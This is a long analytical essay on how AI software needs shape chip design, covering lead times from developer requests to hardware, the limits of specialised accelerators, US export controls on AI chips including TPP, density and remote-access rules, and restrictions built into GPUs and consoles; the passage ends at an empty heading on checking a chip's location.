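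It would also help to compare similar users who had different chips. Export rules left DeepSeek with slower links between its GPUs than American developers had, so differences between its models and theirs might show what the links affected. Larrabee may provide another comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Xeon Phi* describes how the Texas Advanced Computing Center put Intel's Larrabee-derived chip in a supercomputer at about the time Oak Ridge was filling Titan with Nvidia GPUs. If scientists with similar problems chose different methods at the two centres, the chips may have been responsible. But each centre had picked its chips with its own users in mind, so a study would have to follow scientists who moved between the centres or who had no choice of machine.

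## Lead times and what they let a forecaster predict

A forecaster can treat a need that developers published in 2025 as evidence about later chips without settling who influenced whom, provided that the lead time between a published need and the chips that meet it is fairly regular.

### Six lead times

A lead time runs from a documented software need to the first chip on sale that meets it. In the table below, the main start is when developers described or demonstrated the specific need, or when an industry group published the standard. Jalapeño was not a response to a public request, so its main start is when OpenAI began hiring chip designers. The other start is an alternative date that is also defensible.

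| Feature | Main start | End | Lead time | Other start | Lead time from there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth bounds test for shadow volumes | Carmack's account, 2000 | GeForce FX 5900, 2003 | 3 years | Heidmann's stencil-buffer article, 1991 | 12 years |
| Virtual texturing | Carmack's request, 2000 | Radeon HD 7000, 2012 | 12 years | First game to do it in software, 2007 | 5 years |
| Low-level API | Mantle's announcement, 2013 | AMD chips on sale since 2012 | −1 year | Low-level access on the Xbox 360, 2005 | 7 years |
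| FP8 | Training in 8-bit floating point at IBM, 2018 | Hopper, 2022 | 4 years | Papers on low-precision training, 2015 | 7 years |
| Microscaling | Published standard, 2023 | Blackwell, 2024 | 1 year | Microsoft's Brainwave, 2017 | 7 years |
| Jalapeño | First hiring, mid-2024 | First installation, planned for end of 2026 | 2½ years | Public announcement with Broadcom, October 2025 | 1 year |

Mantle needed no new chip, so its lead time can't help a forecaster estimate how long chips take. The median of the other five lead times is 3 years from the main start dates and 7 years from the other start dates. The end dates are also debatable. For example, virtual texturing took only two years if the 3Dlabs P10 counts as the end point, though few gamers owned one.

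Chips take two to three years to develop, so a shorter lead time usually means that the designers began before the need was recorded. Nvidia helped write the microscaling standard and must have been designing Blackwell at the same time, so the one-year figure doesn't measure how fast Nvidia responds to a need. The Jalapeño announcement is an even worse starting point for measuring lead time, because the first chip was about a month from tape-out when OpenAI and Broadcom announced that they were developing accelerators together.

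### A prediction from DeepSeek's list

In a May 2025 paper, DeepSeek asked for hardware that converts numbers to and from LogFMT, its logarithmic 8-bit format. This request is a good subject for a prediction because no chip designer seems to have been working on it already.

The main lead times range from 1 to 12 years, which would put the first such hardware between 2026 and 2037, too wide a range to be useful. The middle three run from 2½ to 4 years. The prediction based on those three is that if any chip company meets the request, the first accelerator or network card to do so will go on sale between November 2027 and May 2029.

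The middle three of the other lead times would move that window to 2030–2032. The earlier window seems the better guess, because DeepSeek named a particular operation and measured the overhead of doing it in software. Its paper is therefore closer to Carmack's notes of 2000 than to the first appearance of a general idea. The paper almost certainly came too late for Nvidia to include the feature in Rubin, since Shan and colleagues report that the chip taped out in October 2025, only five months later.

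The prediction depends on chip design still taking about as long as it used to, but OpenAI's nine months suggest that it may now take less time. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* puts the usual time to design a custom chip from scratch at one and a half to two years. The next table is based on the assumptions that a company took up DeepSeek's request in the month it was published and that its first chips were installed 13 months after tape-out, as OpenAI planned for Jalapeño.

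| Design schedule | Months to tape-out | Tape-out | First chips installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual custom chip | 18 to 24 | November 2026 to May 2027 | December 2027 to June 2028 |
| Jalapeño, counted from first hiring | 16 | September 2026 | October 2027 |
| Jalapeño, counted from first circuit code | 9 | February 2026 | March 2027 |

The usual time for a design from scratch presumably includes deciding what to build, so it is fairer to compare it with 16 months than with the nine-month schedule. That brings the chip forward by only 2 to 8 months, rather than 9 to 15. The window for LogFMT would then open in spring or summer 2027 at the earliest, instead of November.

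### What the nine months leave out

About seven months of hiring and architecture work came before the nine months, and some of the circuits already existed. Tom's Hardware notes that Broadcom works quickly partly because it reuses its own logic across customers' chips.

The nine months ended at tape-out, although OpenAI described them in one line of its June announcement as running "from design to production". Two months later OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and finishing the software. The factory was also making a revised version, which Shan and colleagues expect to do about 25% more work per watt. Rubin went through this stage somewhat faster and began reaching customers about ten months after tape-out.

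The nine months were therefore less than a third of the two and a half years from first hiring to planned installation. If AI eliminated them, more than a year and a half would remain. Since most of the early production is due late in 2027, a forecaster estimating how much computing power OpenAI will have should add about another year.

AI could shorten some of the remaining stages, particularly the software, but it seems less likely to speed up a factory that is already fully booked. Jalapeño's successors will be a better test of this than Jalapeño, because OpenAI now has a team and a working design to start from. According to ServeTheHome, the second generation is meant to improve performance per watt and the third to make fast answers cheaper.

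### Requests that left no record

Five cases are too few for much confidence in a median, and they aren't independent, since two involve Carmack and another two involve Nvidia's AI chips. More seriously, historians find these cases by starting with a feature and looking for whoever wanted it. A developer who emailed a request and never got the feature has usually left no record for them to find.

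All five features in the table reached a chip. Larrabee's fully programmable graphics and the larger hardware textures that id needed in 2012 are clear, well-documented failures. That makes five successes out of seven, or 71%, but the true rate would be lower if every success is on record and only some of the failures are.

| Failures that left a record | Total failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
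| All | 2 | 71% |
| 1 in 4 | 8 | 38% |
| 1 in 10 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 in 30 | 60 | 8% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. A success rate of one in ten doesn't seem too pessimistic, given how many developers have talked to chip companies over 25 years. If the rate is 20%, the chance that LogFMT hardware arrives between November 2027 and May 2029 is about 12%, because three of the five lead times fall in that window. The chance may be lower, since DeepSeek stopped using the format.

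Leaving out failures also makes lead times look too short, because some apparent failures succeed later. A historian writing in 2010 would have counted virtual texturing as a failure, and the table is likewise still missing the slowest successes of the 2020s.

A forecaster can avoid much of this by choosing which requests to track before knowing their outcomes. DeepSeek's paper is useful for this because it records a set of requests in one place. A dozen such lists from different developers would be more useful than more success stories.

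### Bitcoin chips and Lisp machines

Bitcoin mining shows how far specialisation can go when the software never changes. Miners compete to find a number that gives a small enough result when put through SHA-256, a fixed scrambling function. They started with CPUs in 2009, then used GPUs, then FPGAs (chips whose circuits the owner can rewire), and from 2013 ASICs (chips built for one purpose). The first mining ASICs arrived four years after mining began, which fits the lead times above.

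Fuchs and Wentzlaff used data on these chips to study the limits of specialisation in *The accelerator wall* (2019). For the same chip area, the best ASIC did about 600,000 times as much mining as the baseline CPU and nearly 600 times as much as the earliest ASIC. The earliest ASIC therefore did about a thousand times as much as the CPU. Of the later 600-fold gain, a factor of about 300 came from better transistors and only about 2 from better design.

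GPUs lost this market completely. AI developers might abandon GPUs just as quickly if AI settled on one fixed calculation, but models keep changing, and a specialised chip pays off only if the job it was built for lasts more than about three years. The start-up Taalas has taken that risk by building one model, Llama 3.1 8B, into the circuits of a chip. According to a reader's comment under the Tom's Hardware article, the chip runs 8.5 times as fast as a leading rival and uses about a tenth of the power. It measures 815 square millimetres and holds 8 billion weights. At that density, DeepSeek-V3 would need about 84 chips, and most of that silicon would become worthless when a better model came out.

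Lisp machines, computers designed to run programs written in the Lisp language, are a cautionary counterexample. Lisp programs don't declare whether a value is a whole number, a fraction or a list, so an ordinary processor needed several instructions to check the types of two values before adding them. In the 1970s, engineers at MIT's AI laboratory began building computers that attached a few bits to every value to mark its type and checked those bits during the addition. Symbolics and other companies sold such machines from the early 1980s.

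Then general-purpose workstations caught up. Their processors sold in far larger numbers, which paid for faster improvement, and compilers improved enough to avoid many of the checks. Suppose a Lisp machine starts out four times as fast as a workstation, and workstations double in speed every 18 months while Lisp machines take three years. The lead is gone after six years. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in the late 1980s, and Symbolics went bankrupt in 1993.

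Nvidia is unlikely to be overtaken soon the way Symbolics was, because AI chips now sell well enough to pay for fast improvement. A small company with an unusual AI chip is in much the same position as Symbolics, but it competes with Nvidia's GPUs instead of workstations. OpenAI is somewhere in between, since it will buy its own chips in large numbers but they have to improve as fast as Nvidia's to be worthwhile.

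### Why the gains run out

Fuchs and Wentzlaff separate the effect of design from that of manufacturing by dividing a chip's total gain by the gain its transistors alone would have brought. If a new chip is six times as fast as an old one and its transistors account for a factor of four, the return on specialisation is 1.5. They estimated the transistors' share from the data sheets of 2,613 CPUs and GPUs.

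On 24 popular games, frame rates and energy efficiency rose 13- to 16-fold over several generations of GPUs, but the return on specialisation rose by a factor of only 1.0 to 1.6. Better transistors accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Game developers' requests may still have been useful, because frame rates in existing games don't measure what a new feature makes possible in later ones. Keeping the return steady also took effort, since designers had to find uses for many more transistors in each generation.

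The return for neural networks looked different, improving up to sixfold in about four years for two image-recognition networks on FPGAs. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed this to the field being young and expected it to level off. In a summary for SIGARCH, the computer architecture association, they explain that there are only so many ways to lay out a given calculation on a given number of transistors, and a designer can't gain from the same improvement twice. An application important enough to attract specialised chips soon gets nearly optimal ones. They use the term "accelerator wall" for the point at which the gains stop.

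Their reasoning has held up better than their dates. They assumed 5-nanometre manufacturing would be the last step and estimated how much each application could still gain by then. Jalapeño's main die already uses a 3-nanometre process, so the limit is further off than they thought, though new manufacturing steps now bring smaller gains than earlier ones did.

The limit on speedups from shorter numbers is the easiest to foresee. Each halving of a number's length usually doubles speed, so the three halvings from FP32 to FP4 are worth a factor of 8. Only two halvings remain, from 4 bits to 2 and from 2 to 1, for at most another factor of 4.

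The real gain would probably be smaller. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares ways of training in Nvidia's 4-bit format, using models with 8 and 30 billion weights and up to a trillion tokens, and finds that some layers have to stay at higher precision. If a tenth of the work stays in BF16 and each halving of the number of bits doubles the speed of the rest, FP4 is 3.1 times as fast as BF16 instead of 4 times, and a 2-bit format would be 4.7 times as fast instead of 8. Going from 4 bits to 2 would then make training only about 1.5 times as fast.

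Running a trained model tolerates lower precision than training one does. *Bit-by-Bit* shortens only the weights to 2 bits in one set of tests and also shortens the activations in another (*Bit-by-Bit*, 2026). Average accuracy was 56.9% with only the weights shortened and 51.5% with both shortened. Shortening the weights alone saves memory, but a multiplier gets the full benefit only if both of its inputs are short, so the faster arithmetic comes with the larger loss of accuracy.

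Memory limits may still justify very short weights. The scaling law in *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) favours using a fixed amount of memory for more weights instead of more bits per weight. Eight gigabytes can hold 16 billion weights at 4 bits or 64 billion at 1 bit. But if the model uses all its weights for every token, the 1-bit version needs four times as many multiplications, which offsets some of the savings from shorter weights.

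Designers have other options, such as building larger networks of chips and packaging chips more closely with their memory. Some researchers would also make accelerators less specialised. *Area bloating and the future of specialization* (2026) recommends units with a limited ability to change function, which save area and suit chips that stay in use longer. Lu (2026) argues mathematically that once the share of scalable work passes a certain point, specialised hardware is no longer the best investment, however efficient it is.

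This matters most for forecasts that extrapolate past GPU growth over a decade or more. FP16 speed grew by a measured 62% a year, a rate that would give 127-fold growth in ten years, but that includes the one-time arrival of tensor cores. From Volta to Blackwell, which both have tensor cores, it grew by about 51% a year, or 62-fold in ten years. The speed of the ordinary units grew by only about 19% a year from Pascal to Blackwell, or less than sixfold in ten years. The 19% rate is too pessimistic, because Nvidia was giving chip area to tensor cores instead. The 51% rate may be too optimistic, because that reallocation can't continue once the ordinary units have little area left to take.

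A new kind of model could start the process again by creating needs that today's chips serve badly. If the lead times hold, chips that meet those needs would arrive two and a half to four years after developers described them. The new chips would bring another step up of uncertain size, and some of the chips already built for Transformers would lose their value.

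## Export rules that depend on a chip's specifications

Changes in AI software can make a regulation obsolete as easily as a chip. Compute governance, the governing of AI through the chips and data centres it runs on, has so far relied mainly on export rules that set a limit on chip speed. Chip companies respond by selling products just under the limit, so governments steer chip design too, mostly by getting companies to reduce performance. Such rules applied to game hardware more than 20 years before they applied to AI chips.

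### The PlayStation 2 and the Power Mac

Sony put the PlayStation 2 on sale in Japan in March 2000. *Loosened Controls* (Hong, 2000) reports that Japan's trade ministry required a special permit to export the console to the United States and Europe, at first because of its encryption technology. In April the ministry added that the components could be adapted for weapons. Widescreen Review says this was the first console to face controls under Japan's foreign trade law.

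The ministry was thinking of missile guidance. The Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* explains that a guided missile typically carries a camera and sends pictures to an operator, who steers it. Anyone who exported the console without permission risked up to five years in prison or a fine of $18,900.

The ministry simplified the procedure within weeks. DVD Review's *Do they know what they want?* quotes the trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, calling the console "after all, a general-purpose product". The chips hadn't changed, but the ministry now gave more weight to what people would use them for. Sony hadn't offered to change the chips and said it could not compromise its technology just to escape a government control, Widescreen Review reported. Sony had shipped 1.4 million consoles in a month and planned to ship millions more abroad, so strict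 licensing would have been a lot of work for little security.

The United States had similar trouble with personal computers in the 1990s, when it rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and restricted sales of faster ones to countries such as China and Russia. From 1996, the limit for military buyers in those countries was 2,000 MTOPS. Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, exceeded that limit in 1999, and Apple made an advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks.

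The government kept raising the limit, to 85,000 MTOPS in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. The 2002 limit was 95 times the limit six years earlier, a doubling about every 11 months, so officials were responding to more than faster processors. Buyers could also link many cheap, unrestricted computers into a cluster that might match a restricted machine. Enforcing the old limit would have reduced American companies' sales without denying anyone much computing power.

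In 2006 the United States switched to a measure called adjusted peak performance, which counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits and weights it by type of processor. The measure still appears in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls. It suits machines for simulating weapons but works badly for AI chips. Nvidia's B300 from 2025 scores lower than its V100 from 2017 because the B300 has few units for 64-bit arithmetic.

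### Total processing performance

The United States began restricting exports of AI chips as a category in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies this by China's use of advanced computing for military planning, weapons design and surveillance. The rule covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and whose speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value processed, was at least 4,800. The bureau would normally refuse a licence to send such a chip to China.

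The product of speed and bits is now called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-adds per second × bits per number

The 2 counts each multiply-add as two operations. Nvidia's published speeds already include this doubling, so they only need to be multiplied by the number of bits in the format. A chip that supports several number formats is rated by its highest result, excluding gains from sparsity. The A100 does 312 trillion FP16 operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its INT8 speed of 624 trillion gives the same result when multiplied by 8. The A100's links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so the bureau apparently based both limits on this chip.

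The same rule set a much lower limit for a few countries such as Iran and North Korea. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* puts it at 8 trillion operations a second. A year later the bureau made chips that exceeded only this lower limit eligible for an exception for consumer communication devices, presumably because phones and laptops were passing it, as the Power Mac had passed an earlier one.

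In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition on link speed, which Nvidia had been using to stay outside the rule. It added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's die in square millimetres. Only dies with modern, three-dimensional transistors count. Mondaq lists the main new limits. The table also includes the density conditions for the lighter control.

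| | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Strict control | 4,800 or more | Any |
| | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter control | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The density limit stops a company from cutting a fast chip into smaller ones. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,824 and an area of 814 square millimetres. A quarter of it would have a TPP of 3,956, but its density would still be 19.4. A chip with a TPP of 4,700 needs an area of at least 794 square millimetres to bring its density under 5.92, which is nearly as large as a factory can make. Buyers can still get a fair amount of computing power, but it takes a lot of silicon.

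The Bureau of Industry and Security also chose these measures because they were fairly simple. A commenter on the 2022 rule had complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand it. The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculation anyway. A simple formula is easier for exporters to follow, but it also lets a chip company work out exactly how much performance to remove.

The rules treated game cards separately. A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres was exempt if its TPP was below 4,800, whatever its density. Above 4,800, an exporter could notify the bureau and wait for any objection instead of applying for a full licence. Like Fukaya, the bureau considered what people would use a chip for as well as what it could do.

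### The RTX 4090 D

Nvidia's best game card at the time, the RTX 4090, was slightly too fast for the exemption. Nvidia advertises the card's AI speed as 1,321 trillion operations a second, the FP8 figure with sparsity. The rule ignores sparsity, so it counts half that speed. Nvidia stopped selling the card in China and replaced it with the RTX 4090 D.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 4090 D |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 16,384 | 14,592 |
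| Advertised AI speed (trillion operations a second) | 1,321 | 1,177 |
| Without sparsity | 660.5 | 588.5 |
| TPP (multiplied by 8 bits) | 5,284 | 4,708 |
| Die area (square millimetres) | 609 | 609 |
| Performance density | 8.7 | 7.7 |

The original card was 10% over the export limit, and its replacement, the 4090 D, is 2% under it. Nvidia said the new card was about 5% slower in games at high resolution. The 4090 D does 11% less arithmetic per second but has the same 24 gigabytes of memory and the same memory bandwidth, so a language model that fits on the card generates text for a single user about as fast as before.

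The card's density is well above 5.92, so it would have fallen under the strict control if Nvidia had marketed it for data centres. Its legal status therefore depends partly on how Nvidia markets it, although buyers can use it however they like.

### A800, H800 and H20

Nvidia made a series of data-centre chips for China in much the same way, by taking an existing design and reducing whichever specification the current rule measured.

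| | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | 6.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 | 19.4 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | 2.9 |

The A800 appeared in November 2022, a month after the first rule. It differed from the A100 only in having slower links to other chips. Work that fitted on one chip ran just as fast, and much training slowed only modestly. For example, if a group of chips has to combine 20 gigabytes of weight changes after every half-second of arithmetic, the exchange at full link speed takes at least 33 milliseconds with the A100 and 50 with the A800, so each step takes about 3% longer. The slowdown is larger for models whose chips exchange data constantly.

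The H800 followed in 2023 with a larger cut to link speed. Zhao and colleagues note that Nvidia also reduced its FP64 speed, which language models don't need. DeepSeek had to work around the H800's slower links when training V3.

The 2023 rule covered both chips because their TPP was as high as the originals'. For the H20, Nvidia instead cut arithmetic speed to 15% of the H100's, restored the full link speed and provided more memory bandwidth than the H100 had. The H20's TPP is 1.3% below the 2,400 at which the lighter control begins. Its performance density is low because it uses the same large die as the H100 with many of the processors switched off, and the area of the unused circuits still counts.

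These chips are stronger evidence of steering than most of the game cases. The rules came first, the changes reduced performance, and Nvidia sold the full versions elsewhere, which shows what Chinese customers would otherwise have got. But Nvidia could respond in months because it mostly disabled parts of chips it had already designed. So far there is little sign that export rules have changed the designs it sells to everyone else.

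### Why the H20 was good at inference

A limit on a chip's arithmetic restricts training fairly effectively, because training processes many tokens at once and reuses each weight many times. It is less effective for inference, because writing an answer for a few users depends mostly on memory bandwidth. The times below are for a 70-billion-weight model in FP8 and exclude network delays and KV cache memory traffic.

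| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a prompt of 8,000 tokens | 0.57 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Writing one token for one user | 21 milliseconds | 17.5 milliseconds |
| Writing one token for each of 100 users at once | 21 milliseconds | 47 milliseconds |

The H20 takes nearly seven times as long as the H100 to process the prompt, but it generates text faster for a single user. With 100 users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again, and the H100 is more than twice as fast. Long conversations would narrow that gap because they add memory traffic. The TPP limit therefore still raised the cost of serving many users, but by much less than the difference in TPP suggests.

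This became more important as developers started using more computing power to run models. Reasoning models generate thousands of tokens before they answer. Training now also involves generating a lot of text, because in reinforcement learning a model produces many attempts and learns from the better ones. A rule meant to limit training therefore left China with a chip well suited to a growing part of AI work, including some training.

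US officials noticed the problem, and in April 2025 they told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, reports that three months later the government told Nvidia it could resume sales.

Shorter number formats weaken the limit in another way. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 can do 300 trillion operations a second in FP16, 600 trillion in FP8 or 1,200 trillion in FP4. If developers learn to do the same work in FP4 instead of FP16, a chip that complies with the rule becomes up to four times as useful to them while its TPP stays the same.

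### The policy in December 2026

The United States now lets companies sell more chips directly to China than it did under the 2023 rule, but it restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries more tightly. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, the bureau decides case by case on sales of chips that fall below limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth. It still refuses most applications for faster chips.

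| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 6,500 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

The limit on memory bandwidth fixes part of the weakness that the H20 exposed. Nvidia had designed that chip to fit the earlier limits. The bureau names the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips that qualify under the new ones, so it apparently chose them to fit existing chips.

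The conditions also discourage special designs for China. A chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the exporter must explain any change in its specifications since launch. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The exporter must show that the sales won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

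How many chips this lets through depends heavily on the officials who review the applications. According to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the new policy could shrink the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. These ratios match the B300's TPP of about 56,000 divided by the TPP of the H20, the old limit, and of the H200, the new one. The B300 has only twice the memory bandwidth of the H20 and 1.7 times that of the H200. Its TPP is unusually high because of its speed in FP4. In FP8 its TPP would be about 36,000, or 2.3 times that of the H200. The policy change therefore made a large difference to arithmetic-heavy work in FP4, but much less to writing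 answers for a few users.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are. But its guidance didn't clearly cover a foreign data centre that owned the chips and rented them out over the internet.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of that gap on November 19. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips are for a data centre that will give significant computing power to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that starts doing so later also needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total TPP of 12 million, at one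 site or across several linked ones. That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would total about 32 million.

The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the sender meets reporting requirements. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged chips sent to these countries more likely than usual to end up elsewhere. The rule also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the government had never enforced.

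The bureau added a check on chips that companies describe as unsuitable for data centres. Factories already had to presume that an advanced chip was a controlled data-centre chip unless its designer had approval or could show otherwise. Morrison Foerster says the November rule leaves designers in some countries fewer ways to overcome this presumption.

For remote access, however, the bureau went back to measuring TPP alone. A data centre could offer a Chinese company 758 H200s with a combined memory bandwidth of about 3,600 trillion bytes a second, or 214 B300s with about 1,700 trillion, before reaching the threshold. The older H200s are therefore the better choice for generating answers under this rule. The bureau exempted one kind of workload, the recommender systems that online shops and social media use. Because TPP is the same whatever program a chip runs, the bureau will have to rely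 on data centres to report honestly what their customers are running.

### Could AI move to ordinary processors?

All these limits are based on the assumption that advanced AI needs chips that are fast at matrix multiplication. If it could run well on ordinary CPUs, governments would be restricting the wrong hardware, and Intel would matter as much as Nvidia. CPUs are in nearly every computer, and many companies sell them second-hand.

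The best-known evidence for this possibility is SLIDE, a training method that Beidi Chen, Anshumali Shrivastava and colleagues at Rice University published in 2019. They trained a network to predict which of 670,000 Amazon products a customer might want. Training took an hour on a machine with 44 CPU cores and three and a half hours on a V100. The CPU machine's TPP was only about 100, while the V100's was 2,000, so TPP was a very poor guide to which would finish first. A later version of SLIDE, developed with Intel, was up to seven times as fast as the V100.

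SLIDE saves work by skipping most of the units that would produce zero or nearly zero. For a given input, most units in a network of this kind do so, but an ordinary program calculates them all. To predict which units matter, SLIDE gives the input and each unit's weights a short code, chosen so that similar lists of numbers usually get the same one, and looks for units whose code matches the input's. A simple code for two numbers could record whether their sum is positive and whether the first is larger. The input (3, 1) gets the code "yes, yes". So does a unit with weights (5, 2), whose result is 3 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 17. A unit with weights (−2, 4) gets "yes, no", and its result is −2, which the network would replace with zero.

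The program files every unit under its code, looks up the input's code and calculates only the units it finds there. The Amazon network's last layer has 128 inputs, so calculating all 670,000 units takes about 86 million multiplications. If the look-up finds 3,000 units, calculating them takes 384,000. The remaining work reads from scattered places in memory, which CPUs handle better than GPUs.

But this network suited the method unusually well because most of its weights were in one output layer. DeepSeek-V3 has about 129,000 possible next tokens, but its output layer has only about 0.9 billion weights, or 2.5% of the 37 billion the model uses per token. Skipping that layer entirely would save very little. SLIDE can also skip units in other layers, but networks differ in how many of their units are inactive, and the best kind of code depends on the data. The CPU machine was also no cheaper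 than the GPU.

GPUs also improved quickly. The B200 is 18 times as fast as the V100 in FP16, so a sevenfold lead over the V100 would mean little today unless CPUs had improved nearly as much. The largest models need thousands of processors working together, but SLIDE's results came from a single machine. A start-up founded by Shrivastava trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on CPUs, but a model of that size is very small by current standards.

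AI developers did adopt the idea of skipping weights, in a form that suits accelerators. Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 skip most of their weights for each token, but they do so in large blocks, so the chip can still multiply dense matrices. As a result, these models still run on the chips that TPP was designed to measure.

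## Restrictions built into chips, consoles and drivers

Export rules limit who can buy a chip, but they can't stop someone from using a chip that has already been smuggled. Some researchers and lawmakers therefore want AI chips that report their location or work only with permission. Game companies have restricted what customers can do with their chips for more than 20 years, with very uneven results.

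### Nvidia's limit on mining

In early 2021 people were buying game cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that GPUs mined well, and gamers could hardly find a card at its official price. That February, Nvidia announced that the software for its new RTX 3060 would recognise Ethereum mining and roughly halve its speed. It also introduced separate mining cards, which had no display outputs. In May it extended the limit to newly made versions of three pricier game cards.

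Nvidia said it wanted gamers to get the cards. It also had a commercial reason, since miners sell their used gaming cards when a boom ends, and those compete with new ones. Mining cards don't create this problem because gamers can't use them. But they brought in only about $550 million in the 2022 financial year, compared with $12.5 billion from gaming.

Halving the speed could more than halve a miner's profit. Suppose an $800 card earns $6 a day and uses $1 of electricity, so it pays for itself in 160 days. At half the speed, it earns $3 a day, uses the same electricity and takes 400 days to pay for itself.

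The driver, the card's firmware (its built-in software) and the chip were supposed to check one another so that nobody could remove the limit on mining speed. Within a month, Nvidia itself released a test driver without the limit. Miners recovered much of the lost speed on the limited cards during 2021 and all of it by May 2022, about 15 months after the first such cards went on sale. Ethereum ended mining that September by switching to another way of confirming transactions, and Nvidia then dropped the limit.

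It's hard to say how much the limit helped gamers, because cards stayed expensive through 2021, partly due to a general chip shortage. A similar limit on AI would also be harder to make work. Ethereum mining was one fixed calculation, whereas AI programs keep changing, and training a model uses the same matrix multiplications as running one.

### The GeForce licence

Nvidia has also tried to restrict the use of its game cards by contract. In late 2017 it changed the licence for its GeForce drivers so that the software was "not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing. Nvidia said that the cards weren't built to run around the clock in crowded racks, and that it didn't mean to stop researchers from using them non-commercially. The restriction also protected sales of its data-centre cards, which cost several times as much.

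The Japanese hosting company Sakura Internet reportedly withdrew servers with Nvidia's consumer cards. Nvidia doesn't seem to have sued anyone over the license term, and cloud companies later rented out RTX 4090s openly. Large companies with lawyers may have obeyed it anyway, but there would be little evidence of it.

Nvidia's hardware restrictions have probably done more to separate the two markets. The RTX 4090 and the professional RTX 6000 Ada use the same chip design, but the professional card has twice the memory and cost more than four times as much. The game card also multiplies FP16 matrices at half speed if it adds up the products in FP32, as training usually requires. A buyer can ignore a licence, but nobody seems to have removed this limit.

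The licence term may help Nvidia argue that GeForce cards qualify for the lighter treatment of game cards under the 2023 export rules, a use the company didn't have in mind in 2017.

### Consoles

Console makers have gone furthest in building restrictions into the processor. When a modern console starts, it runs a small program stored permanently inside the chip. That program runs the next one only if it carries the maker's digital signature, which outsiders can't forge. Each program then checks the one after it in the same way, up to the game.

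The first Xbox, from 2001, used a processor much like a PC's, and Microsoft hid the secret startup code in a neighbouring chip. Andrew Huang, then a student at MIT, read the code as it travelled between the two chips and published his findings within months. Microsoft responded in the Xbox 360 of 2005 by having IBM put the startup code and memory encryption on the processor itself. IBM also added fuses that the console could blow to record an update, which stopped owners from going back to older software with known flaws.

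The new processor resisted attacks for years, but within about six months people were playing copied discs on the Xbox 360 by altering its disc drive, which had much weaker protection. Microsoft later fixed a flaw in the console's software with an update. In 2011 hackers published a physical attack on the processor that updates couldn't fully block. AMD's chip for the 2013 Xbox One included a separate security processor, and nobody publicly ran pirated games on that console in its first ten years.

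Tony Chen, who worked on the Xbox One's security, said in a 2019 talk that Microsoft designed the console assuming the attacker would own it. Such a design only has to make an attack unprofitable. If a pirate saves $60 a game, an attack that costs $600 in equipment per console pays off only after ten games. Microsoft also let owners run their own programs in a developer mode, so skilled hobbyists had less reason to break in. A government, or a smuggler with an AI server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, can afford a much more expensive attack.

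Microsoft could require all this because it ordered the chips, signed the software and ran the online service, from which it could ban altered consoles. It also earned a share of every game sold, so piracy reduced its income. Players accepted the restrictions to get the games.

A mistake in such a design can be permanent. In 2018 researchers found a flaw in the startup code of the Nvidia chip in Nintendo's Switch. Nintendo had sold more than 14 million Switches, and it couldn't fix them with an update because the code was part of the chip.

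### Checking where a chip is

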